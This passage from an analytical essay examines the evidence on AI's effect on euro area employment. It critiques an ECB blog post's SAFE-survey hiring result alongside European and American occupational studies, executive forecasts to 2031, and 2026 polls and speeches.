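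Converting the 0.28 points into jobs requires a guess about how much the extra firms grew. If each added 5% to its workforce, or two people at a firm with 40 employees, employment would be higher by 7% × 4% × 5%, or 0.014%. Euro area employment was 176.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026), a release from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. If the firms in SAFE were typical of the whole economy, AI would have added about 25,000 jobs in a quarter. Under the ordered probit's assumption that significant users were also less likely to shrink, including the job cuts they avoided would bring the figure to just over 40,000.

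Eurostat reports employment growth to one decimal place, and 0.1% of euro area employment is about 177,000 people, so an effect of 40,000 would be too small to show. It would probably also be smaller than a routine revision. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% and employment up by 0.1%* (2026), published in September, put second-quarter employment at 176.4 million. In December, Eurostat put third-quarter employment at 176.6 million and reported no growth from the second quarter, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upward, probably by around 200,000.

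Job losses would be just as hard to see. If every significant user cut its workforce by 1% in a quarter, which would be remarkable for those firms, total employment would fall by 0.07%. Eurostat would report employment growth about a tenth of a percentage point lower, and economists could attribute that to many other causes. Stable national employment is therefore good evidence that AI has not caused mass redundancies, but almost no evidence about whether the heaviest users are adding or cutting jobs.

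A small effect among lighter users could easily outweigh the 4-point gain among significant users. Infrequent and moderate users make up 64% of firms. If AI made them just 1 point less likely to expand, the share of all firms expanding would fall by 0.64 points, more than twice the gain from significant users. A 1-point difference is too small for the survey to detect, so even if every published estimate is correct and causal, the overall effect on the number of expanding firms could be negative.

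### The two European studies behind the post

Lebastard and Sondermann say their results agree with most European research on current and near-term effects, and they cite two studies in a footnote as support. Both studies examine which occupations grew, not which firms did.

Albanesi and colleagues, two of whom work at the ECB, used the EU Labour Force Survey for 15 euro area countries and the United Kingdom from 2011 to 2019. They sorted workers by detailed occupation and by six broad sectors, and tested whether combinations more exposed to AI gained a larger share of employment. A job's exposure is how closely it matches what AI can do, whether or not any employer uses AI for it. One measure of exposure, by Felten and co-authors, links progress in applications such as translation and image recognition to 52 abilities that jobs require. The other, by Webb, compares the wording of patents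 with that of job descriptions.

Ranking 25 percentiles higher in AI exposure was associated with a 2.6% larger employment share on Webb's measure and a 4.3% larger one on Felten's. These are relative changes, so an occupation with 1% of all jobs would have ended up with about 1.03% or 1.04%. Albanesi and colleagues found this association among high-skilled jobs, but no significant association among low- and medium-skilled ones.

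The two measures differ on which jobs are most exposed to AI. Felten's puts mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians at the top, while Webb's puts livestock farmers there. The economists call the two rankings "quite similar" and quote a correlation of 0.64, but in their table that figure is the correlation between Webb's AI measure and his measure of exposure to ordinary software. The correlation between the two AI measures is only 0.20. Despite this difference, both measures give results with the same sign, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is hard to say exactly what they both measure.

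A rising share also does not mean more jobs in total. If employment fell from 100 people to 90 while exposed occupations grew from 30 to 31, their share would rise from 30% to 34%. Albanesi and colleagues correctly say that their analysis is "silent on effects of AI on aggregate employment and wages", but they contradict this elsewhere by writing that the result supports the idea that AI "would not result in lower aggregate employment". They also say that their results are not causal, and their data stop almost three years before the release of ChatGPT.

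The other study, *AI and employment in Europe* (Guarascio and Reljic, 2025), covers EU countries from 2012 to 2022, so it includes only the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. Guarascio and Reljic calculated each occupation's average annual employment growth in each country and compared it with a newer version of Felten's exposure measure. They allowed for the age, sex, education, nationality and contract type of the workers in each occupation in 2012. Employment grew 0.46 percentage points a year faster in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed to AI.

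That estimate has a standard error of 0.27, so its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 1 point. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The difference was 1.36 points before controls were added, and most of the reduction came from controlling for workforce characteristics. Much of the faster growth in exposed occupations therefore reflected the kinds of people who worked in them, such as graduates.

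Guarascio and Reljic also conclude that only countries with stronger innovation systems, such as the Netherlands, Germany and France, saw gains, but the evidence for this is thin. The estimates for the most and least innovative groups, 0.85 and 0.65, are well within each other's margins of error, although only the first is statistically significant. The estimate for the group that includes Italy and Spain is much lower, at 0.14, but too imprecise to rule out gains as large as in the other groups.

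The second study compares occupations within a country, so, like the first, it can't measure any effect AI had on that country's total employment. Both studies and the ECB post found that the jobs or firms closest to AI did better than others. But neither study helps establish whether AI added jobs overall, and neither covers the technology that most firms in SAFE were using in 2025.

### Employment and unemployment in late 2026

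According to Eurostat, employment in the third quarter of 2026 was unchanged from the previous quarter and about 700,000 people, or 0.4%, higher than a year earlier. Hours worked rose by 0.5% over the year, so employers were not cutting hours instead of jobs.

Unemployment also rose, from 6.3% in October 2025 to 6.6% in October 2026, according to Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026). The number of unemployed people grew by 507,000 to 11.6 million. Employment and unemployment can rise together when more people look for work, so the increase doesn't show that jobs are disappearing.

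The pattern across countries does not suggest that AI is causing the rise in unemployment. In the Netherlands, where 85% of firms in SAFE use AI and 23% use it significantly, unemployment was 4.0% in both years. In Italy, which has the lowest share of AI users in the survey, unemployment rose from 5.7% to 6.5%, accounting for two-fifths of the euro area's increase. Comparing two countries is a poor test, since they differ in much more than AI, but if heavy AI use were noticeably raising unemployment, the Netherlands would be the first place to look for it.

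Output grew by 1.3% over the year, faster than employment, so output per worker rose by about 0.9%. AI could have contributed, but so could an ordinary recovery, in which firms get more out of the staff they kept during a weak period. Ireland also inflates the figure, because its GDP jumped by 5.9% in a single quarter.

Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, reviewed the evidence on AI at a conference in Frankfurt on 23 March 2026. In *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026) noted that Aldasoro and colleagues had found no adverse effect on employment in the EU. He saw "little evidence of a substantial effect" on jobs in the euro area so far. He said the risks of displacement had not yet materialised and called the ECB's evidence so far inconclusive.

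Lane cited conflicting evidence. In SAFE, firms that used AI intensively did extra hiring. But in regular telephone calls with the ECB, very large non-financial companies had named AI-enabled changes to their work processes as one of the main reasons for "a rather lacklustre employment outlook", even though business was improving.

The telephone contacts deserve more weight than public layoff announcements, because a company talking privately to a central bank isn't trying to impress investors. They also cover large firms, about which SAFE has the least information, since only about 30 in the December round reported significant use. Both findings could be right, because small firms could be hiring while the largest plan to manage with fewer people. The telephone survey also covers the outlook, while the 4% refers to a quarter that had already begun.

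### Whether American evidence applies

Lebastard and Sondermann argue that European and American studies are hard to compare because the scale of investment in AI and the extent and timing of adoption differ so much. Lane similarly said that US evidence "cannot be directly transposed" to Europe. They are right about investment: according to Lane, digital investment was about 13% of all investment in the euro area in 2025, against 27% in the United States.

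The ECB's research on American jobs looks much gloomier than the blog post. In *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer (2026) sorted occupations by the risk that AI will replace the people in them. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% in high-risk occupations, such as graphic design, and grew by 13% in low-risk ones, such as electrical work. They estimated a gap of about 15 percentage points when they compared jobs within the same detailed sector, so that the decline of a whole industry would not count as an effect of AI. The gap widened faster after ChatGPT appeared, but wages did not diverge significantly.

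Moder and Pommer wrote that their analysis "confirms that AI has already led to a reallocation of jobs". That is too strong, because they had no data on which employers used AI. They also compared each later year only with 2019, so they could not check whether the two groups of occupations were already diverging before then. They mention a study by Lambert and Schindler finding that the jobs most exposed to generative AI are also the ones that moved to working from home, a change that could have affected hiring by itself. They call the consequences of AI for total US employment inconclusive.

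Exposed occupations did well in the European studies and badly in Moder and Pommer's American analysis, but the difference could come from the years or the index used instead of the continent. Moder and Pommer studied a later period and used a different index from the European studies. Felten's measure gives a computer programmer and a computer science teacher the same exposure. The index in the American analysis gives the teacher a lower risk than the programmer because it adjusts for how far AI assists people instead of replacing them.

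Separating these explanations requires applying the same method to the same years in the EU and the United States. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Across the Atlantic*, using data that the company Revelio Labs compiles from online CVs. They followed 2,150 large companies in the EU and 3,907 in the United States from January 2021 to October 2025. Within each company, they compared employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with employment in the least exposed fifth.

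| Change between October 2022 and October 2025 | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level employment | −8.1% | −8.6% |
| Junior employment | −6.4% | −7.2% |
| Associate-level employment, one step above junior | +17.2% | +10.3% |
| Entry level, most exposed jobs relative to least exposed | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior level, most exposed jobs relative to least exposed | −4.0% | −5.3% |

The declines at the lowest career level are very similar in Europe and America. The clearest difference is at the next level up, where European companies expanded considerably more than American ones.

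Some of the similarity may come from the sample, because a multinational with more than 300 positions in both regions appears in both datasets. The results for both regions also share a weakness. Bagnoli and colleagues tested three measures of exposure on a sample of 30 American companies and chose the one based on the tone of news coverage because it best sorted the declines in employment. Choosing a measure by how well it fits the outcome makes a link between exposure and job losses more likely to appear, but is less likely to have made the two regions look alike.

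Differences in investment and adoption are a good reason not to apply an American percentage to Europe, but the two economies can still be compared, and the best available comparison finds similar patterns at large companies. These patterns are also compatible with the ECB post, since a growing company can still employ fewer juniors. However, the companies that Bagnoli and colleagues studied all have more than 500 positions, while small firms account for the extra hiring in SAFE. Their data can't show whether small American firms that use AI heavily are also hiring more.

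## How long "not yet" may last

Lebastard and Sondermann based their conclusion that AI is not yet replacing jobs on two quarters of hiring in 2025 and on what firms expected to do over the following year. Firms answered the questions about AI use in late 2025, so their plans run to about the end of 2026, and nearly all of that period is now over. Most forecasts of job losses from AI extend further ahead, so they bear on how long the post's conclusion will hold but don't contradict it.

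### What firms planned for 2026

Lebastard and Sondermann found no marked difference in hiring plans between firms that were already using or investing in AI and firms that weren't. But firms that planned to invest in AI over the next year were more likely to expect their workforce to grow. This held regardless of how much they planned to invest in AI, and even after accounting for their overall investment plans. The economists concluded that AI investment was unlikely to cause a pause in hiring over the next year.

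Controlling for overall investment helps, because a firm that expects to spend more on everything probably expects to hire as well. But it doesn't remove selection, since firms with a budget for AI may be more optimistic about hiring for other reasons. If AI projects themselves required staff, firms with larger AI budgets should plan more hiring than firms with small ones. The post reports only that the association is positive at every level, not whether larger budgets went with more planned hiring.

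The result for current users is a little hard to reconcile with the extra hiring in late 2025. If heavy use of AI made firms grow steadily, significant users should have expected to keep growing faster than other firms. They may have expected this, but the post doesn't describe their plans separately, and any average over all users would mostly reflect the many firms that were only experimenting with AI. Ferrando and colleagues separately estimate faster growth at significant users, but their estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

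### How well firms predict themselves

Some firms answer SAFE in consecutive rounds, so Ferrando and colleagues could compare what these firms expected with what they later reported. Expectations about productivity matched the outcome in 68% of cases, which the economists call "reasonably strong predictive accuracy".

The productivity measure sorts firms by whether their turnover did better than their headcount. It did at only 31% of the smallest firms and 41% of the largest. If those shares are typical, someone who predicted "no improvement" for every firm would have been right between 59% and 69% of the time. More firms expected to become more productive than actually did.

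The 68% is an even rougher guide to employment. A firm can predict its productivity correctly but get its headcount wrong, for example if it expects higher sales with the same staff but ends up with the same sales and fewer staff. The measure also leaves out firms whose sales and headcount both rose, and it covers only the next three months, while the hiring plans in the ECB post cover a year.

More direct evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses long-running surveys in which senior executives forecast their own firm's sales and employment for the next 12 months. These forecasts closely match the outcomes, so executives seem to know quite well whether their firms are about to grow.

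It is much less clear that executives can predict how AI will affect their headcount. They have years of experience with orders, budgets and staff turnover, but almost none with AI. Nobody can properly check such a forecast afterwards either, because nobody can observe how many people the firm would have employed without AI.

### Forecasts for two to five years

The post refers to a longer forecast, a June 2025 ifo Institute survey that asked German companies about the next five years. In it, 27.1% of companies expected AI to lead to job cuts, 5.2% expected it to add jobs, and about two-thirds expected no change. Industrial companies were the most likely to expect cuts, at 37.3%, while over 80% of construction companies expected no change. Some technology-related service companies expected their workforce to grow by more than 10%.

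The 27.1% of companies that expected cuts foresaw an average reduction of about 8%. If those companies were of typical size, the cuts would amount to about 2.2% of all jobs, before counting any jobs that other companies add. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 0.4% a year, which an ordinary upswing could easily hide. Clemens Fuest, ifo's president, expected productivity gains to take "a few years" to have measurable effects on the labour market. ifo does not appear to have repeated the question. Its 2026 surveys covered pay and the replacement of graduates instead, so it is unknown whether German companies have become more pessimistic about headcount.

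Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about AI's past and expected effects. More than 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and the average effect was essentially zero. In Germany, the only euro area country in the study, 95% reported no effect, and the average effect was a 0.07% increase in employment.

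The same executives predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. British firms expected a fall of 1.4% and American firms 1.2%. German firms expected less change, though more of them predicted cuts than additions.

These averages depend on a guess about the biggest cuts. Executives chose from five ranges, and the economists counted every predicted cut of more than 5% as 7.5%. About 8% of firms chose that range. If the cuts at those firms averaged 15%, the overall forecast would be a fall of about 1.3% instead of 0.7%.

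The most recent forecast is in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), which uses a mid-2026 survey of 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Managers reported how they expected AI to affect hiring over the next two years, separately for entry-level and experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would lead firms to hire more experienced people to supervise it. Managers instead expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced staff, and to reduce entry-level hiring even more.

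| Period | Survey | What AI would change | Expect less | Expect more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Rost and Stephany | Hiring of entry-level staff | 31.3% | 5.5% |
| Two years | Rost and Stephany | Hiring of experienced staff | 24.9% | 10.1% |
| Three years | Yotzov and colleagues | Number of employees | 26% | About 11% |
| Five years | ifo Institute | Number of employees | 27.1% | 5.2% |

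The share of firms that expect AI to reduce hiring or headcount hardly varies with the period they are asked about. If executives had a timetable in mind, many more should expect cuts within five years than within two. The surveys cover different countries, sectors and dates, and a firm can hire less without shrinking, so the similarity may partly be a coincidence. But it suggests that many executives generally believe AI will save labour and don't have much idea when.

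Such beliefs can also change quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter, they expected a 1.4% reduction.

### Why a firm can hire now and shrink later

Suppose a wholesaler with 100 employees starts moving its order processing to AI in late 2025. It hires two people to connect the new system to its stock records and keeps all its order clerks because it still needs the old process, so SAFE records an increase in employment. In 2027 the wholesaler switches off the old process, and over the following year it doesn't replace five clerks who leave, which brings it down to 97 employees.

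An executive at this firm could have correctly reported growth to SAFE in December 2025 and, in the same week, correctly predicted a 3% fall in employment because of AI. One explanation Lebastard and Sondermann suggest for the extra hiring is that firms need people to run AI alongside their old processes. If that is the main reason, much of the hiring could be temporary.

The surveys also measure different things. SAFE records whether headcount rose, whatever the reason, while Yotzov and colleagues asked only about AI's effect on headcount. A firm that expects a new branch to raise its headcount by 5% and AI to reduce it by 1% is still planning to hire.

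The predicted effects are also small for a single firm. At a firm with 40 employees, a 0.7% fall over three years is about a quarter of one job.

### The case for later displacement

Only 7% of firms in SAFE made significant use of AI, so most had not yet reorganised their work around it. Until they do, the time individual employees save doesn't make a post redundant. *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (António Dias da Silva, Lebastard and Sondermann, August 2026) used the ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey of about 20,000 people in 11 euro area countries to study AI at work. According to the Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), 52% of workers used AI and saved a median of three hours a week.

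At a firm with 40 employees, those figures would mean about 21 users who together save 63 hours a week, the equivalent of more than one and a half full-time jobs. But the firm can't immediately cut that many jobs, because the saved hours are spread across 21 of them. It would first have to reassign the remaining work so that some posts became unnecessary. Firms that have only begun to use AI may therefore have much potential displacement still ahead of them.

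The technology is also improving. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, became much more capable during 2026, after the firms in SAFE had answered. An experiment by Rost and Stephany helps show why this matters. They asked managers whether they would use AI instead of an entry-level employee to meet a hypothetical, lasting need for extra capacity. A random half of the firms received a description of standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, and the other half received a description of tasks that require judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations.

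Managers rated how likely they were to use AI on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 among those who read about standardised tasks and about half a point lower among those who read about complex ones. Because firms received their descriptions at random, the difference must come from the tasks rather than the kind of manager who answered. If managers hesitate because they doubt that AI can handle complex work, better agents could remove some of that hesitation. But the experiment measured stated intentions, and managers wanted a person to check AI's output even for standardised tasks.

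If firms cut jobs because of AI by leaving vacancies unfilled, the decline would be slow and hard to see. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce employment how they would do it. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. A firm with 40 employees, four of whom leave each year, would have 20 vacancies over five years. To shrink by about 8% in that time, the average cut that affected firms expected in the ifo survey, it would need to leave only three of them unfilled. AI would reduce its headcount in three of the 20 quarters, and its SAFE responses would show nothing unusual in the other 17. Some firms could already have begun cutting jobs this way without much effect on the ECB's results.

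### The case that it stays small

Adoption may stay slow because using AI heavily requires skills and equipment that many firms lack. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms most often cited a shortage of AI skills as a barrier, followed by concerns about data, privacy and ethics, and by systems that don't work with AI. Buying better software does little to solve any of these problems. Business investment in the euro area is also on course to grow by only about 12% between 2021 and the end of 2027, compared with 40% in the United States, according to a Greek report on the ECB's November research.

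Checking AI's work also takes up some of the time AI saves. Workers who used AI but did not get more done most often cited the time they needed to check and correct the results, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, which reported on the same research. Firms may still need experienced people to read documents even if they need fewer people to draft them.

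Higher sales could save many of the remaining jobs. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over three years. If sales stayed constant, they could manage with about 1.4% fewer people. They predicted that employment would fall by only half as much because they also expected to sell about 0.8% more. The executives weren't asked to forecast jobs at new firms or jobs supported by extra spending, and these could reduce the loss further.

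Germany's population is ageing as well. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, argues that there will be more work than workers in the coming years and that AI will help to fill the gap. Bitkom has an interest in presenting AI favourably, but the point is reasonable. A firm that uses AI for work it couldn't find anyone to do isn't taking a job from anybody. But it matters which workers are scarce, because a shortage of nurses does not help a clerk whose job has disappeared.

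Slow adoption and skill shortages seem more likely to delay displacement than to prevent it, because firms can train people and replace old systems. The scale effect is the stronger reason to expect small losses, since it can last as long as customers keep buying more when prices fall or products improve.

### What people have reported since the survey

Only some of the evidence from 2026 describes changes that have already happened, and much of that relies on people's own explanations of why they happened. For example, Bitkom polled 1,003 people in Germany by telephone in February and March, including 550 in work. Of those workers, 22% said their employer was cutting posts or not refilling them because of AI, according to heise's *AI can replace the boss*.

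heise presented this as one in five companies already cutting positions. It is one in five employees, and the figure includes posts that employers simply left empty. With 550 workers, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so chance is not the main problem. Employees can see that a colleague has not been replaced, but they often have to guess why. Only 38% said that their employer gave them access to AI tools, which makes 22% look rather high.

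The poll seems to conflict with the executive survey, in which 95% of German firms reported no effect on employment. Large companies may explain part of the difference. A company with 10,000 employees counts once in a survey of firms, but Bitkom could have called any of those employees. If cuts were mostly at large companies, the small share of firms making them could employ a large share of workers. A firm can also leave a post unfilled without reducing its total headcount if it hires elsewhere. Even so, the poll is better evidence of what German employees believe than of how many jobs AI has displaced.

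Employers' reports of their own decisions deserve somewhat more weight. The employment law firm Littler surveyed nearly 500 executives, lawyers and human resources leaders across Europe, and Hürriyet Daily News reported that 28% had seen workforce cuts linked to AI, up from 13% in 2025. Another 32% reported reduced hiring. These figures include cuts employers made in anticipation of using AI, so AI may not have taken over any work yet. People who answer an employment law firm's survey are more likely than most to be dealing with redundancies, so 28% is a poor estimate for European firms in general, but this bias doesn't easily explain why the share doubled in a year. The increase is the clearest sign in these surveys that the situation Lebastard and Sondermann described may be changing, although the fashion for attributing layoffs to AI could have contributed to it.

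In the ECB's surveys, the share of workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, which is good evidence that its use has spread. According to the August post, as reported in The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026), the time savings may already be partly visible in the euro area's productivity figures. The largest savings were in programming, data analysis and automating repetitive tasks. These results show that one condition for displacement is increasingly present, but they don't show that employers have used the saved time to reduce staff.

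Dimitris Georgarakos, Geoff Kenny and Justus Meyer reported in *AI, jobs and prices* (27 November 2026) that consumers surveyed in June thought AI was more likely to increase their risk of losing their job over the next year than to raise their household's income or improve their job opportunities. These answers express a fear, and workers have no special knowledge of their employers' plans. In the United States, employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues even expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected AI to reduce it.

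Workers' forecasts of adoption are also hard to take literally. On average, respondents to the ECB's survey expected 46% of workers in their sector to use AI in five years, up from 34% in the previous year's forecast. Yet 44% of workers already used it at least weekly in August 2026. The more plausible explanation is that people underestimate how many of their colleagues use AI, much as executives in SAFE underestimated their competitors' use, rather than that they expect almost no further growth.

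The ECB's consumer survey separately asks workers how likely they are to lose their job for any reason. The average answer rose from 8.2% in January 2026 to 8.8% in April, according to the Cyprus Mail's *consumer inflation perceptions jump while growth outlook weakens* (2026). A weaker economy could explain this small increase without AI.

In March, Lane had described AI's overall effects on employment as "limited and uncertain". In mid-October, WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reported that he expected growing use of AI to weaken workers' position. In a speech in the United States on 30 October, the ECB's *AI adoption in Europe* (2026), he said that AI adoption was "reshaping the euro area economy", according to Europe Data's *AI adoption helping to 'reshape the euro area economy', says ECB's Lane* (2026). The change observed is mostly spending. Digital investment was about 3.3% of the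 euro area's GDP in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026).

The speech also included an ECB scenario in which output rises while the number of jobs in information technology falls. The scenario is based on assumptions and is not evidence that these jobs have started to disappear. But this part of the economy matters a great deal for the hiring result, because 28% of firms in information technology, communications and research made significant use of AI in SAFE, four times the average for all firms. If those firms stopped growing, the extra hiring among significant users could shrink or vanish even if nothing changed at other firms.
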